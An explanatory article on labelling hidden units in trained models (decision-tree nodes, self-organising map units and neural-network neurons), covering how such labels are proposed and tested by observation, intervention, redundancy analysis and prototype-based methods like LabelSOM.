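# Post hoc interpretation of hidden units in trained models: how units are labelled and how labels are tested

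## What a hidden unit is, and what a label says about it

Post hoc interpretation of hidden units means working out what the internal parts of a trained machine-learning model respond to and do, and describing this in words. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, or from a structure, that a training procedure fitted to examples. The model computes intermediate results between its input and its prediction, and the elements that compute them usually have no names.

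A hidden unit is an internal element of a trained model whose role came from training rather than from a designer. Its activation is the number it produces for a given input, and a label is a short human-readable description of what the unit responds to or does. The term goes back at least to the 1980s in neural-network research. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used it for units whose states the task does not specify. The modeller decides what the inputs stand for and the training examples supply the correct outputs, but training determines when a hidden unit is on, as a by-product of reducing the error at the output. They wrote that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". They did not count the "feature analysers" of earlier networks as true hidden units, because their input connections were fixed by hand.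 The same criterion works for models that are not neural networks.

A post hoc explanation is made after the model is trained. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) contrasts models built to be explainable, such as decision trees, with models built without regard for explanation and explained afterwards. The distinction is not strict. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language-processing networks, points out that post hoc methods often work on explainable models too, so a tree's nodes can also be labelled after training. The survey also records a standing complaint that post hoc methods produce false explanations.

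### Three kinds of unit

A decision tree sorts cases into classes through a sequence of tests. The cases in Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, are Saturday mornings, which he describes by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and the class is whether the morning suits some unspecified activity. Each internal node holds a test on one input variable, and each leaf holds the name of a class. If $C$ is the set of cases that arrive at a node, and its test $T$ has possible outcomes $O_1, \dots, O_w$, the node divides $C$ into the subsets

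$$C_i = \{x \in C : T(x) = O_i\}.$$

Quinlan's program, ID3, chooses the tests during training by calculating how much each variable reduces the uncertainty about the class. Across fourteen training mornings, outlook reduced it by 0.246 bits, humidity by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029, so ID3 put outlook at the root. Sunny mornings then go to a test of humidity, rainy mornings go to a test of wind, and overcast mornings go straight to a leaf. A node's activation can simply be 1 for a case that reaches the node and 0 for any other.

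A self-organising map is a grid of units, usually two-dimensional, in which every unit holds a vector with the same variables as the data. That vector is the unit's prototype. For an input $x$, the winning unit $c$ is the one whose prototype $m_i$ lies closest:

$$c = \arg\min_i \lVert x - m_i \rVert.$$

Kohonen (2013) describes the training in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*. For each input, the algorithm finds the winner, then adjusts it and its neighbours on the grid to match that input better. Similar prototypes therefore end up near one another. A map unit outputs a distance, so a small value means a strong response. The units get their names only after training, in a separate step that Kohonen calls calibration.

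A multilayer perceptron is a neural network in which units sit in layers, each layer taking its input from the ones below. A hidden neuron multiplies each incoming value $y_i$ by a weight $w_{ji}$, adds up the products, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. In the version Rumelhart and colleagues trained,

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_j}},$$

so the activation $y_j$ always lies between 0 and 1. One of the inputs has a constant value of 1, and its weight, the bias, acts as a threshold that the rest of the sum has to overcome. Training adjusts all the weights. Other nonlinear functions will do as well, and many later networks use one that turns every negative total into zero.

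Large language models contain neurons of much the same sort. Most such models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, where information moves between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the feed-forward layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V,$$

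where $x$ is the model's internal vector for the text up to that position. Neuron $i$ owns one row of each matrix. The row $k_i$ of $K$ determines its activation, $f(x \cdot k_i)$, and the row $v_i$ of $V$ is what it adds to the layer's output, in proportion to that activation. The modest 16-layer model they studied has 4,096 such neurons per layer and 65,536 in all. Some newer models use a gated variant, which Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, set out: each neuron has two input vectors, whose responses the layer multiplies together, and one output vector.

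A neuron in a language model has a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so describing its activity over a whole passage with one number requires a way to combine them. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) takes the average, while Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) take the maximum in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. A neuron that activates strongly on only one word of a long sentence looks nearly inactive under the average but strongly active under the maximum.

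### A unit as a set of inputs

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, described a unit that is active for old people in a network that stores family relationships. Saying that the unit's activity means "old" invites an argument about whether the network understands what old means, so Hinton suggested specifying "the set of people for which the unit is active" instead. Each unit then splits all the people into two subsets, and training becomes a search for splits that make the regularities of the domain easy to express.

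All the units above pick out sets in this way. The humidity node in Quinlan's tree corresponds to the five sunny mornings out of the fourteen. A map unit corresponds to the inputs nearer to its prototype than to any other. A neuron with activation $a(x)$ corresponds to $\{x : a(x) > \theta\}$ for some threshold $\theta$.

For a neuron, the investigator has to choose the threshold that decides which inputs belong to its set. Trees and maps don't require this choice. A morning either reaches a tree node or does not, and a map gives every input a definite winner (ties aside), although the distances show when an input lies almost midway between two prototypes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero. Other researchers count only some top percentage of activations, which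 *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes as typical when people judge a label by the strongest examples. The set above zero may be many times larger than the set at the top, so a label can fit one and fail on the other. Hinton had remarked in a footnote that units with intermediate activity levels have borderline cases, and that treating their sets as clear-cut is a useful idealisation.

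A label also picks out a set. Huang and colleagues take the label "years between 2000 and 2003" to stand for all the strings that fit it, including "2001" and "the year before 2002". There are infinitely many of these strings, so a test can only use a sample. The boundaries of the set can also be unclear, because English speakers disagree on whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

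Checking a label then means comparing the inputs that activate the unit with the inputs the label describes. In a toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron is active on the first three of six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" is too narrow, "animal" is too broad, and "pet" fits exactly. But "dog or cat" fits exactly too, and telling it apart from "pet" would take another picture, such as one of a hamster. The probing dataset, the inputs on which someone records a unit's activations in order to label it, therefore limits which labels anyone can tell apart.

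### Three claims inside one label

Labelling a neuron "war" could mean that the neuron fires on text about war, or that the model becomes more likely to write about war when the neuron fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show that these can differ. One feature (their term covers single neurons and other directions in a model's internal space) activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but promotes the concept of war in the output. The two topics are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a label based only on the feature's inputs or only on its outputs would mislead about the other.

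An input-side label describes what makes the unit respond. Oikarinen and colleagues say it should approximate, in terms a person can follow, the function from input to activation. Testing it takes observational evidence, gathered by running inputs through the model, recording the activations and comparing them with the label's predictions. Huang and colleagues state the strict version, in which the neuron should activate on all the inputs the label covers and on no others, so the test must include inputs the label doesn't cover. The inputs should also differ from those used to write the label. A label is faithful if it agrees with the unit's behaviour on these new inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a looser test, in which a language model writes five sentences that fit the label and five that do not, and the label passes if the average activation is higher on the fitting ones. This catches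 plainly wrong labels, but a neuron that fires only on dogs could pass under the label "pets".

An output-side label describes what the unit's response changes later in the model. Testing such a label requires intervening on the unit, not just observing its activations, because a unit may carry information that the rest of the model never uses. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching a unit off or fixing its value to see what changes. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, for example, sets the chosen neurons to zero and leaves the others as they were. If ablation damages the output, the unit matters to something, but it may not have the specific effect the label describes. Huang and colleagues test for that effect directly. They give the model the prompt "The year after Y is", which it should complete correctly for every year, then replace one neuron's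 activation with the value it had for a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer with the year after that different one.

This kind of test gave no evidence that neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, played the causal role implied by the labels GPT-4 had given them, even though the labels tested were among the highest-scoring. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the labels to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that the labels misdescribe the inputs the neurons respond to, because several neurons may carry the same information, in which case changing one may make no difference.

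The neuron's output vector is another source of evidence on the output side, and using it takes less computation. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's final internal vector into token scores gives a list of the tokens the neuron promotes most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues class this evidence as correlational, unlike evidence from forcing the unit to a high value and recording how the model's output scores change.

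There is little reason to treat a label for what excites a neuron as a substitute for a label for what it promotes. Geva and colleagues checked how often the token a neuron promotes most is the one that comes next in the text that excites it most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and agreement rose only to about 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance agreement would be 0.0004%, so the two sides are related. The test is also strict, since it uses one token and one text per neuron and assumes that every layer uses the same internal coordinates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found much the same with written labels. Labels based on the inputs that excite a unit did better on the input test, labels based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, and combining the two sources generally did best on both.

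The distinction between what a unit responds to and what it changes also applies to simpler models, where it is easy to overlook. In Quinlan's tree, the humidity node responds to sunny mornings, and its output changes how the tree classifies them. Forcing the test to return "normal" on a sunny morning with high humidity changes the classification from unsuitable to suitable.

Anyone who labels a unit also assumes, usually without saying so, that it makes sense to describe that unit on its own. Oikarinen and colleagues define a unit as a part of a network that can have an independent meaning, and whether a given neuron has one is an empirical question. *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, describes networks in which a neuron need not have one. Each unit in these networks stands for a broad set of items, and the overlap between the active units' sets identifies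 a particular item. A reader with an accurate description of one unit would then know little about what the network is representing at that moment.

Researchers have not settled this claim. Doing so requires comparing neurons with other ways of dividing up the model, to see whether neurons give shorter and more accurate descriptions of it, and measurements on a single unit cannot show this. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated things. They treat the choice of parts as the first step of interpretation, before description and validation, and note that when a description fails its test, either the description or the choice of parts may be at fault. In support of using neurons, *Language Model Circuits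 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined the neurons in a 500-node circuit for making verbs agree with nouns and found several whose labels fit the task, including one for singular nouns and third-person pronouns.

A label needs less of this evidence when more of the unit's meaning can be read from the model itself. In a decision tree, each node's condition is written out, for example "humidity = high". A map unit has no written condition, but its prototype uses the same variables as the data, so a person can see what kind of input it stands for. A neuron in the first hidden layer of a perceptron has weights on named input variables. Deeper in the network, and throughout a transformer, a neuron's weights apply to the outputs of other unnamed units, so a label has to rest mainly on what people observe when they run the model or interfere with it.

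## Decision trees: nodes that state their condition but not their meaning

Nobody needs a probing dataset to find out when a decision-tree node is active. Its condition is the conjunction of all the test outcomes on the way down from the root. If the path to node $n$ tests the variables $x_{i_1}, \dots, x_{i_k}$, and continues towards $n$ only when each value lies in a set $S_j$, then

$$n \text{ is active} \iff (x_{i_1} \in S_1) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_{i_k} \in S_k).$$

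This condition excludes the node's own test. The humidity node in Quinlan's weather tree is active on every sunny morning, whatever the humidity. The high-humidity leaf below it is active on mornings that are both sunny and humid.

A decision tree states the exact condition for reaching each node, but that condition is often not a label anyone would want to use. Suppose a node in a medical tree sits below six tests, on tumour size, affected lymph nodes and four blood values. A doctor would rather call it "early-stage cases" than recite six inequalities. But the tree doesn't supply that name, and "early-stage" has its own definition, which may cover patients who fail one of the six tests. Someone has to propose the name, then compare the patients who reach the node with the patients doctors call early-stage. The exact condition makes this comparison easy to run.

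### One function, different nodes

The function "$x_1$ or $x_2$" outputs 1 when at least one of two binary variables is 1. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use a tree for it that tests $x_1$ first. If $x_1$ is 1, the tree outputs 1 at once. If $x_1$ is 0, a second node tests $x_2$ and the tree outputs its value. A tree that starts with $x_2$ computes the same function by different paths:

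| $x_1$, $x_2$ | Output | Path if $x_1$ is at the root | Path if $x_2$ is at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | not $x_1$, not $x_2$ | not $x_2$, not $x_1$ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | not $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_2$ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | $x_1$ | not $x_2$, $x_1$ |
| 1, 1 | 1 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |

Each tree has one internal node below its root. This node is active when $x_1 = 0$ in the first tree and when $x_2 = 0$ in the second. The trees compute the same function, but their internal nodes are active on different sets of inputs. A node's meaning therefore depends on the particular tree and is not a fact about the function, let alone about the subject matter.

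A small change in the training data can cause a swap like this. Quinlan's fourteen mornings include two that were both overcast and humid. If we leave out either one and repeat ID3's calculation on the other thirteen, humidity reduces the uncertainty by 0.219 bits and outlook by 0.214, so ID3 puts humidity at the root instead. The humidity node used to be active on five sunny mornings and is now active on all thirteen. The finished tree still gives the same answer as the old one for every possible combination of weather, but anyone who had labelled the humidity node "sunny mornings" would have to withdraw the label.

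The two variables were not especially close beforehand. Fourteen examples is a tiny dataset, though, and a root chosen from thousands of cases should be less likely to change. Deep nodes are more of a concern because they receive few cases even when the dataset is large. Before labelling one, it is sensible to retrain the tree on resampled data and check whether any node still receives roughly the same cases.

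### Tests that play no part in the answer

The three-leaf tree with $x_1$ at its root sends the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ down the path "not $x_1$, and $x_2$". When $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, so "not $x_1$" is not part of the reason for the output. It is still part of the leaf's condition, because an input with both variables at 1 reaches a different leaf. The full path is therefore correct as an input-side label, which describes the inputs that reach the leaf, but misleading as an output-side label, which explains why they get their output.

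Izza and colleagues make "the reason" precise with an idea from logic, the prime implicant. A set of conditions $E$ explains the prediction $\pi$ if it guarantees the prediction and no smaller part of it does. Writing $\mu$ for the function the tree computes, the first requirement is

$$\forall x: \Big[\bigwedge_{l \in E} l(x)\Big] \rightarrow \mu(x) = \pi,$$

and the second is that this fails for every proper subset of $E$. A path is redundant if it contains conditions that such an explanation can do without.

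For some functions, every decision tree that computes them exactly has a path with redundant conditions. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* for the function "at least one of $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is 1". Whichever variable the tree tests first, a 1 settles the answer and a 0 leaves the same problem with one fewer variable. This repeats down to the last variable, so some path has $m$ conditions, where the first $m-1$ variables tested are 0 and the last is 1. The first $m-1$ conditions are redundant because the last is sufficient by itself. Changing the order of the tests only changes which path has redundant conditions.

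A tree has no redundant paths only if every path is a prime implicant, and Izza and colleagues argue that few functions allow this. "Exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1" is one that does, because knowing one variable never settles the answer. But every tree for "$x_1$ and $x_2$" has a redundant path. If the tree tests $x_1$ first, for example, the path "$x_1$, not $x_2$" leads to the output 0, although "not $x_2$" alone guarantees that output.

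To find the unneeded conditions, the procedure lets one variable on the path take any value, then searches the tree for a newly reachable leaf with a different prediction. If there is none, it drops the variable and tries the next. In the 2020 experiments, this took a fraction of a second per tree on average.

Those experiments used public datasets and two tree-learning programs, IAI with a maximum depth of six and ITI with pruning. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's were redundant. The share varied widely between datasets. IAI's tree for recognising handwritten digits had no redundant paths, while 86% of the paths in its tree for the "car" dataset were redundant, and those paths could lose 45% of their conditions on average. The redundant paths covered 20.1% of the possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. Every combination of values counts equally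 in these last two figures, including combinations that no real case has, so the share of actual cases could be higher or lower.

Redundant paths occur in small trees as well as in large or badly trained ones. Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other published work, and every one has at least one redundant path. In optimal sparse trees, which special algorithms keep small so that people can read them, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant.

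Trimming a path doesn't always produce a single short label either. In a deep tree for the coil2000 dataset, one path of ten tests had 39 irreducible explanations, each of two to four variables. All 39 are correct, so a person who wants one name for the leaf has to choose among them on other grounds.

These results concern complete paths, which end in a prediction. An internal node usually has leaves of several classes below it, so its conditions do not guarantee a single prediction, and the definition of redundancy does not apply. Describing what such a node does requires both its condition and the subtree below it. This is another reason people want a name for the node, and it also makes the name hard to check from the path alone.

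### Nodes that test a weighted sum

So far every node has tested one variable. A multivariate node, also called an oblique node, tests a weighted sum of several:

$$w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d > t.$$

Where the boundary between two classes runs diagonally through the data, one such test can replace a long staircase of single-variable tests. The tree becomes shorter, but each node becomes harder to read. Consider a node with the test

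$$0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 - 0.4x_3 > 0.2$$

on three binary variables. A case passes if it has $x_1$ or $x_2$ without $x_3$. It also passes if it has both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and then $x_3$ makes no difference. Working that out takes a minute with three variables and would be hopeless with thirty. The condition is still explicit, but it is now no easier to read than a first-layer neuron in a perceptron.

One compromise is the m-of-n split, which Dancey (2008) covers alongside oblique splits in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*. A case passes if it meets at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions, such as two out of three symptoms, which a person can still follow. By contrast, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, convert a neural network into a multivariate tree that reproduces its decisions exactly. They then add methods for bringing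 the tree's rules closer to common sense, since exact conditions are not necessarily readable.

### Names before training and names after it

One way to get meaningful nodes is to choose their names first. In structured induction, which Shapiro and Niblett developed for chess endgames in the early 1980s, an expert divided the problem into named intermediate concepts before any learning. The program then learned a small tree for each concept and used that tree's output as a variable in the tree above. A node in the upper tree therefore tests something a chess player already has a word for. These concepts are not hidden units by the criterion of Rumelhart and colleagues, because a person fixed their role in advance. The method avoids most of the labelling problem, but it takes the expert's time, and someone still has to check that the tree learned for each concept classifies positions as the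 expert would.

Neural-Backed Decision Trees reverse the order: the nodes come from a trained network, and the names come afterwards. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, start with an image classifier whose last layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class. They cluster these vectors into a tree, so that classes with similar vectors sit close together, and give each inner node $i$ the average of the vectors for the classes $L(i)$ below it:

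$$n_i = \frac{1}{|L(i)|} \sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k.$$

The network's earlier layers turn an image into a vector $x$. At each node, the probability of moving to a child $j$ increases with the inner product of $n_j$ and $x$, and the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. The nodes are multivariate, and their input variables have no names either. Wan and colleagues also train the network further to make the intermediate decisions more accurate, so only the naming is entirely post hoc.

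Candidate names come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. A node above "dog" and "cat" gets the closest category they share, "mammal". Wan and colleagues treat this name as a hypothesis, because it is based only on the classes below the node and not on how the node sorts images. To test whether a node separates animals from vehicles, they collect images of animals and vehicles from classes outside the training set, such as elephants, and count how many the node sends to the side that matches the name. If the count is low, they try another name.

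They ran this test on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they checked whether the original network's final prediction fell in the right category.

| Names for the two sides of the node | Unseen classes | Node correct | Original network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal / vehicle | 71 | 74.79% | 66.08% |
| Placental / vertebrate | 36 | 54.89% | 45.50% |
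| Carnivore / ungulate | 19 | 67.78% | 51.37% |
| Motor vehicle / craft | 9 | 77.78% | 69.33% |

The names for the first and last nodes are fairly well supported. "Placental / vertebrate" is not, since random guessing would score 50%, and the names were poorly chosen because placental mammals are vertebrates. The node's lead over the original network is also partly an effect of the comparison, because a node has only two options while the network chooses among ten classes, some of which may belong to neither side. This objection does not apply to the first row, where all ten classes are animals or vehicles.

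A node can score well on a test of its name even if the name is wrong. When Wan and colleagues ran photographs of seashores through a tree, it placed 88% in a group they describe as vehicles with a blue background, mostly as "ship", although the photographs contained no ships. The model was relying partly on the water. A test that uses only animals and vehicles could miss this, since many vehicles appear against sea or sky, and a node that detects backgrounds would send them the right way. WordNet could not have supplied the better name because it is a list of nouns, and Wan and colleagues found nodes that seemed to group classes by shape or setting, such as pencils with wires (both cylindrical) and fish with boats (both in water).

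Some nodes may have no good name. The tree from a network with 97.62% accuracy separated all the animals from all the vehicles, but the tree from a network with 93.64% accuracy grouped airplanes with cats and frogs. Wan and colleagues suspect that more accurate networks arrange their classes in ways that make more visual sense, though two networks are weak evidence for this.

### How well people read trees

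Several experiments have measured how well people can follow a tree's conditions. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared binary trees with decision tables, ordinary rules and oblique rules. Business students with no experience of any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and also found tables the easiest to use. At least for beginners, then, whether a tree is the most readable kind of model, as it is reputed to be, depends on what it is compared with.

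In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied differences between trees by putting 98 questions to 69 respondents, including novices and experts in data mining. The trees in the main tasks had 3 to 11 leaves and 2 to 4 branches per node. Each respondent saw the whole range, so the analysis could compare the same person's results on different trees. The researchers recorded how long each answer took and whether it was correct, and asked how hard the question felt.

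The most important factor was what they call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to consult to answer the question. It mattered more than the number of leaves, which researchers often use as a stand-in for comprehensibility. A large tree can be easy to use when a shallow leaf answers the question and hard when the question requires a deeper one. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measures that weight the depths of the leaves instead of just counting them. The finding also suggests that deleting redundant conditions should help readers, but Izza and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. They measured the length of the explanations and the time needed to compute them.

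Both studies asked people questions about a tree they were given, so they show how well people follow conditions but provide little evidence on whether a person's name for a node would be right. The surveys by Wan and colleagues come closer to testing this, because participants saw names such as "animal" and "mammal" along the path. In one survey, participants had to pick the one misclassified image out of three without seeing the final prediction. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses with the named path, against 87 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. Guessing would give about 200, so the named path helped only a little, and the gap is large mainly because people did so badly with the maps. The task was also made harder because the path left out the last decision, where about 37% of the tree's errors occurred.

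Another survey used images so blurred that people could barely classify them unaided. Participants saw two competing predictions, one from the tree with its named path and one from an ordinary network with a saliency map. They sided with the tree in 312 of 600 responses, or 52%, although it was right in only 30% of the examples. The ordinary network was right equally often, but participants chose it in only 167 responses. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust. It is also a reason to test the names, because people sided with the tree and its named path much more often than the tree was right.

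## Self-organising maps: labelling units from their prototypes and their data

A map unit's prototype uses the same variables as the data, so anyone with a map of animals can look up a unit's value for "feathers". The prototype doesn't show which values matter, though. A prototype for text may have thousands of values, most close to zero, and only a few explain why some inputs were assigned to that unit and others to a neighbouring one.

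### How training sets a prototype

Training starts from prototypes with random values, or with values copied from randomly chosen inputs. It then repeats four steps, as Roiger (2007) explains in *Analyzing, Labeling and Interacting with SOMs for Knowledge Management*:

1. Pick an input $x$ at random.
2. Find the winning unit $c$.
3. Move the winner's prototype, and those of its neighbours on the grid, part of the way towards $x$.
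4. Lower the learning rate and shrink the neighbourhood.

The third step changes the prototype of unit $i$ to

$$m_i(t+1) = m_i(t) + \alpha(t)\, h_{ci}(t)\, [x(t) - m_i(t)],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $h_{ci}$ usually gets smaller the further unit $i$ is from the winner. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the winner has the value 0.2 for "feathers" when a hen comes up, whose value is 1. With $h = 1$, the winner's value rises to 0.6. A neighbour that also started at 0.2, but has $h = 0.5$, only reaches 0.4. Large early moves lay out the rough arrangement and small later ones settle it. Training stops after a fixed number of rounds, or once the arrangement is stable.

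A finished prototype therefore resembles the inputs its unit wins and, to a lesser extent, the inputs that neighbouring units win. This resemblance makes prototypes useful for labelling, but the neighbours' influence can give a unit between two groups of inputs a prototype unlike any input.

### Names, planes and borders

The most direct way to label a map is to look at it and write names on it. In *LabelSOM*, Rauber considers this fine for small maps of familiar data but unworkable for large maps with many variables. In *Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploratory Data Analysis and Data Mining*, van Heerden (2017) adds that analysts may favour what they expect to find, and that two analysts, or one analyst on two days, may interpret the same map differently. Van Heerden still thinks human insight can often produce better labels than an algorithm.

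Another simple method is to label each unit with the names of the inputs it matches best. Rauber does this for a map of 6 by 6 units trained on 16 animals. The birds occupy the upper half and the mammals the lower half, with hunters mostly on the left. Readers can see this pattern only because they already know the animals. Rauber also trained a map on 48 abstracts from a university department. Each abstract's name combined three letters of an author's name with the name of a conference, so an outsider would learn almost nothing from the labels.

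If the inputs are already sorted into classes, an easy way to label a unit is to give it the class that most of its inputs belong to. WEBSOM, a project that mapped articles from Usenet discussion groups, named each unit after the newsgroup that most of its articles came from.

Without classes, a person can label units using displays of the prototypes. A component plane colours each unit by its prototype's value for one variable. On the animals map, the plane for "feathers" would be bright where the birds are and dark elsewhere. Someone can look through the planes for all 13 animal attributes in a few minutes, but the abstracts have 482 variables, one for each word, which is too many to look through comfortably.

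The U-matrix shows how far each unit's prototype is from those of its neighbours, often as a landscape in which large distances form ridges. It helps locate the boundaries between labels but doesn't supply the labels. On one of Roiger's maps of newsgroup postings, a small region about Turkey and Armenia had large distances around it, and no postings mapped to the units along its edge. Both facts support giving the region its own label.

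### LabelSOM: variables on which a unit's inputs agree

LabelSOM, Rauber's method, chooses variable names automatically. Let $C_i$ be the set of inputs that unit $i$ wins. The method calculates a quantisation error for each variable $k$, which is the total distance between the inputs' values and the prototype's value:

$$q_{ik} = \sum_{x_j \in C_i} \sqrt{(m_{ik} - x_{jk})^2} = \sum_{x_j \in C_i} |m_{ik} - x_{jk}|.$$

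If all the inputs at a unit have the same value for a variable, the prototype will have nearly that value too, and the error will be close to 0. LabelSOM labels each unit with the variables that have the smallest errors.

However, a label chosen by small errors alone could consist entirely of words that none of the abstracts contain. Any group of abstracts lacks most of the 482 words, and an absent word has an error of about 0 because its value is 0 in every abstract and in the prototype. LabelSOM therefore also requires $m_{ik}$ to exceed a threshold $\tau$.

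The animals data make this easy to check by hand. The table records 13 yes-or-no attributes for each animal. Consider a hypothetical unit that wins hen, duck and goose, with its prototype exactly at their mean:

| Attribute | Hen | Duck | Goose | Prototype | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 legs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feathers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Likes to fly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
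| Likes to swim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eleven attributes have an error of 0. Eight of them are absent from all three birds: medium, big, 4 legs, hair, hooves, mane, hunting and running. By error alone, "hooves" would be as good a label as "feathers". Rauber's threshold for the animals, $\tau = 0.2$, removes all eight and leaves "small", "2 legs" and "feathers". "Fly" and "swim" also pass the threshold, but their errors are large because the birds differ on them.

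Whether "fly" and "swim" stay out of the label depends on how many attributes it must contain. In *Automatic Labeling of Self-Organizing Maps*, Rauber and Merkl fix the number in advance and take the attributes with the smallest errors among those above the threshold. With five per unit, as on the animals map, the label would again include "fly" and "swim", and the full label would be true only of the goose.

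Scaling the data can also change the label. Rauber and Merkl scaled each animal's row to length 1 before training, so an animal with few attributes gets a larger value for each one. On the scaled rows, the three shared attributes have an error of 0.14 rather than 0. The mean for "fly" drops below the threshold, to 0.15, while the mean for "swim" stays above it, at 0.32. The label would then be "small, 2 legs, feathers, swim", although the hen does not swim.

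### Shared attributes are not always distinctive

LabelSOM finds what the inputs at a unit have in common, but doesn't compare them with the inputs at other units. The label "small, 2 legs, feathers" is true of all three birds at the hypothetical unit, but it is also true of the dove, the owl and the hawk, which map to other units.

None of the three birds hunts, so the label could also include "does not hunt", which $\tau$ removed. This would exclude the owl and the hawk, leaving the dove as the only wrong match. Rauber accepts that absent attributes can be characteristic in some kinds of data, though not in text, where there are far too many of them. In the table's terms, the unit wins exactly the small birds that either swim or don't fly, but a list of shared attributes cannot express that "or".

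"2 legs" and "feathers" raise a different problem, because they coincide on all 16 animals. The seven birds have both and the nine mammals have neither, so no test on these animals can show which of the two a unit tracks. "4 legs" and "hair" coincide as well. The component planes for "2 legs" and "feathers" would look alike, since every update that moves a prototype shrinks the difference between its two values by the factor $1 - \alpha h$. In a self-organising map, we can at least tell from the distance formula that the unit responds to the pair, because the formula counts both attributes equally. The label "2 legs" alone would fit every animal in the table but mislead about a human, who has two legs and no feathers.

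Some units win no animals. The owl and the hawk have identical rows, as do the horse and the zebra, so at most 14 of the map's 36 units can win one. The rest still have prototypes, and LabelSOM still labels them. One of them received the label "small, 2 legs, big, 4 legs, hair", which Rauber explains as a mixture of birds and mammals. No animal is both small and big. The unit has this label because updates from both groups have shaped its prototype, and the label is mainly useful for showing that the unit lies on a border. The quantisation errors can't have helped to choose these attributes, because every error is 0 for a unit with no inputs.

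A unit can also be labelled from its prototype alone. Van Heerden describes a method by Serrano-Cinca that rescales all values to between −1 and 1 and selects the variables whose values are furthest from 0. This works for units that win no data examples, and it gives very low values the same weight as very high ones. For the unit with the hen, duck and goose, it would select eleven attributes. These would restore the useful absence "hunts: low", but would also include seven other absences, such as "hooves: low", that aren't needed to tell birds apart.

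### Forty-eight abstracts

The abstracts are a more realistic test, because a person can't simply scan the data. Rauber gave each word a high value in an abstract if it was frequent there and rare in the others, then trained a 7 by 7 map and allowed up to ten labels per unit. Units in one corner shared labels such as "skeletal plans", "clinical", "guideline" and "patient", from work on planning medical treatment. Units in another corner shared "gait", "pattern" and "malfunction", and a third group shared "software", "process" and "reuse". Joining neighbouring units that shared labels gave eight regions.

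The labels for single units are less convincing. Rauber and Merkl examine one unit that represents a single abstract about how people walk. Its labels are "gait", "pattern", "platform", "aiming", "bio-feedback", "effects", "diseases", "active", "compensation" and "employ". They judge that these describe the abstract sufficiently, but "aiming" and "employ" would mean little to someone who hadn't read it. When only one input maps to a unit, the error can't measure agreement among inputs, only how closely the prototype matches that one text. The map has 49 units for 48 abstracts, so units with very few inputs must be common.

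The evidence for the labels is the researchers' own reading of papers from their department. They did not test whether the labels would let an outside reader predict which unit a new abstract would go to. Rauber is modest about the result, suggesting that a person could pick the best terms from the automatic list.

### Labels for regions

On a map with thousands of units, most readers want names for regions. Roiger trained a map of 75 by 55 units on about 20,000 postings from 20 newsgroups, merged similar units into regions with a clustering algorithm, and chose each region's label from the labels of its units. With 30 regions, many labels were good. "Bike" covered mostly the motorcycle group, "team" the hockey group, and "god" three groups about religion or atheism. The largest region, labelled "list", contained postings from all 20 groups that had little in common except being short.

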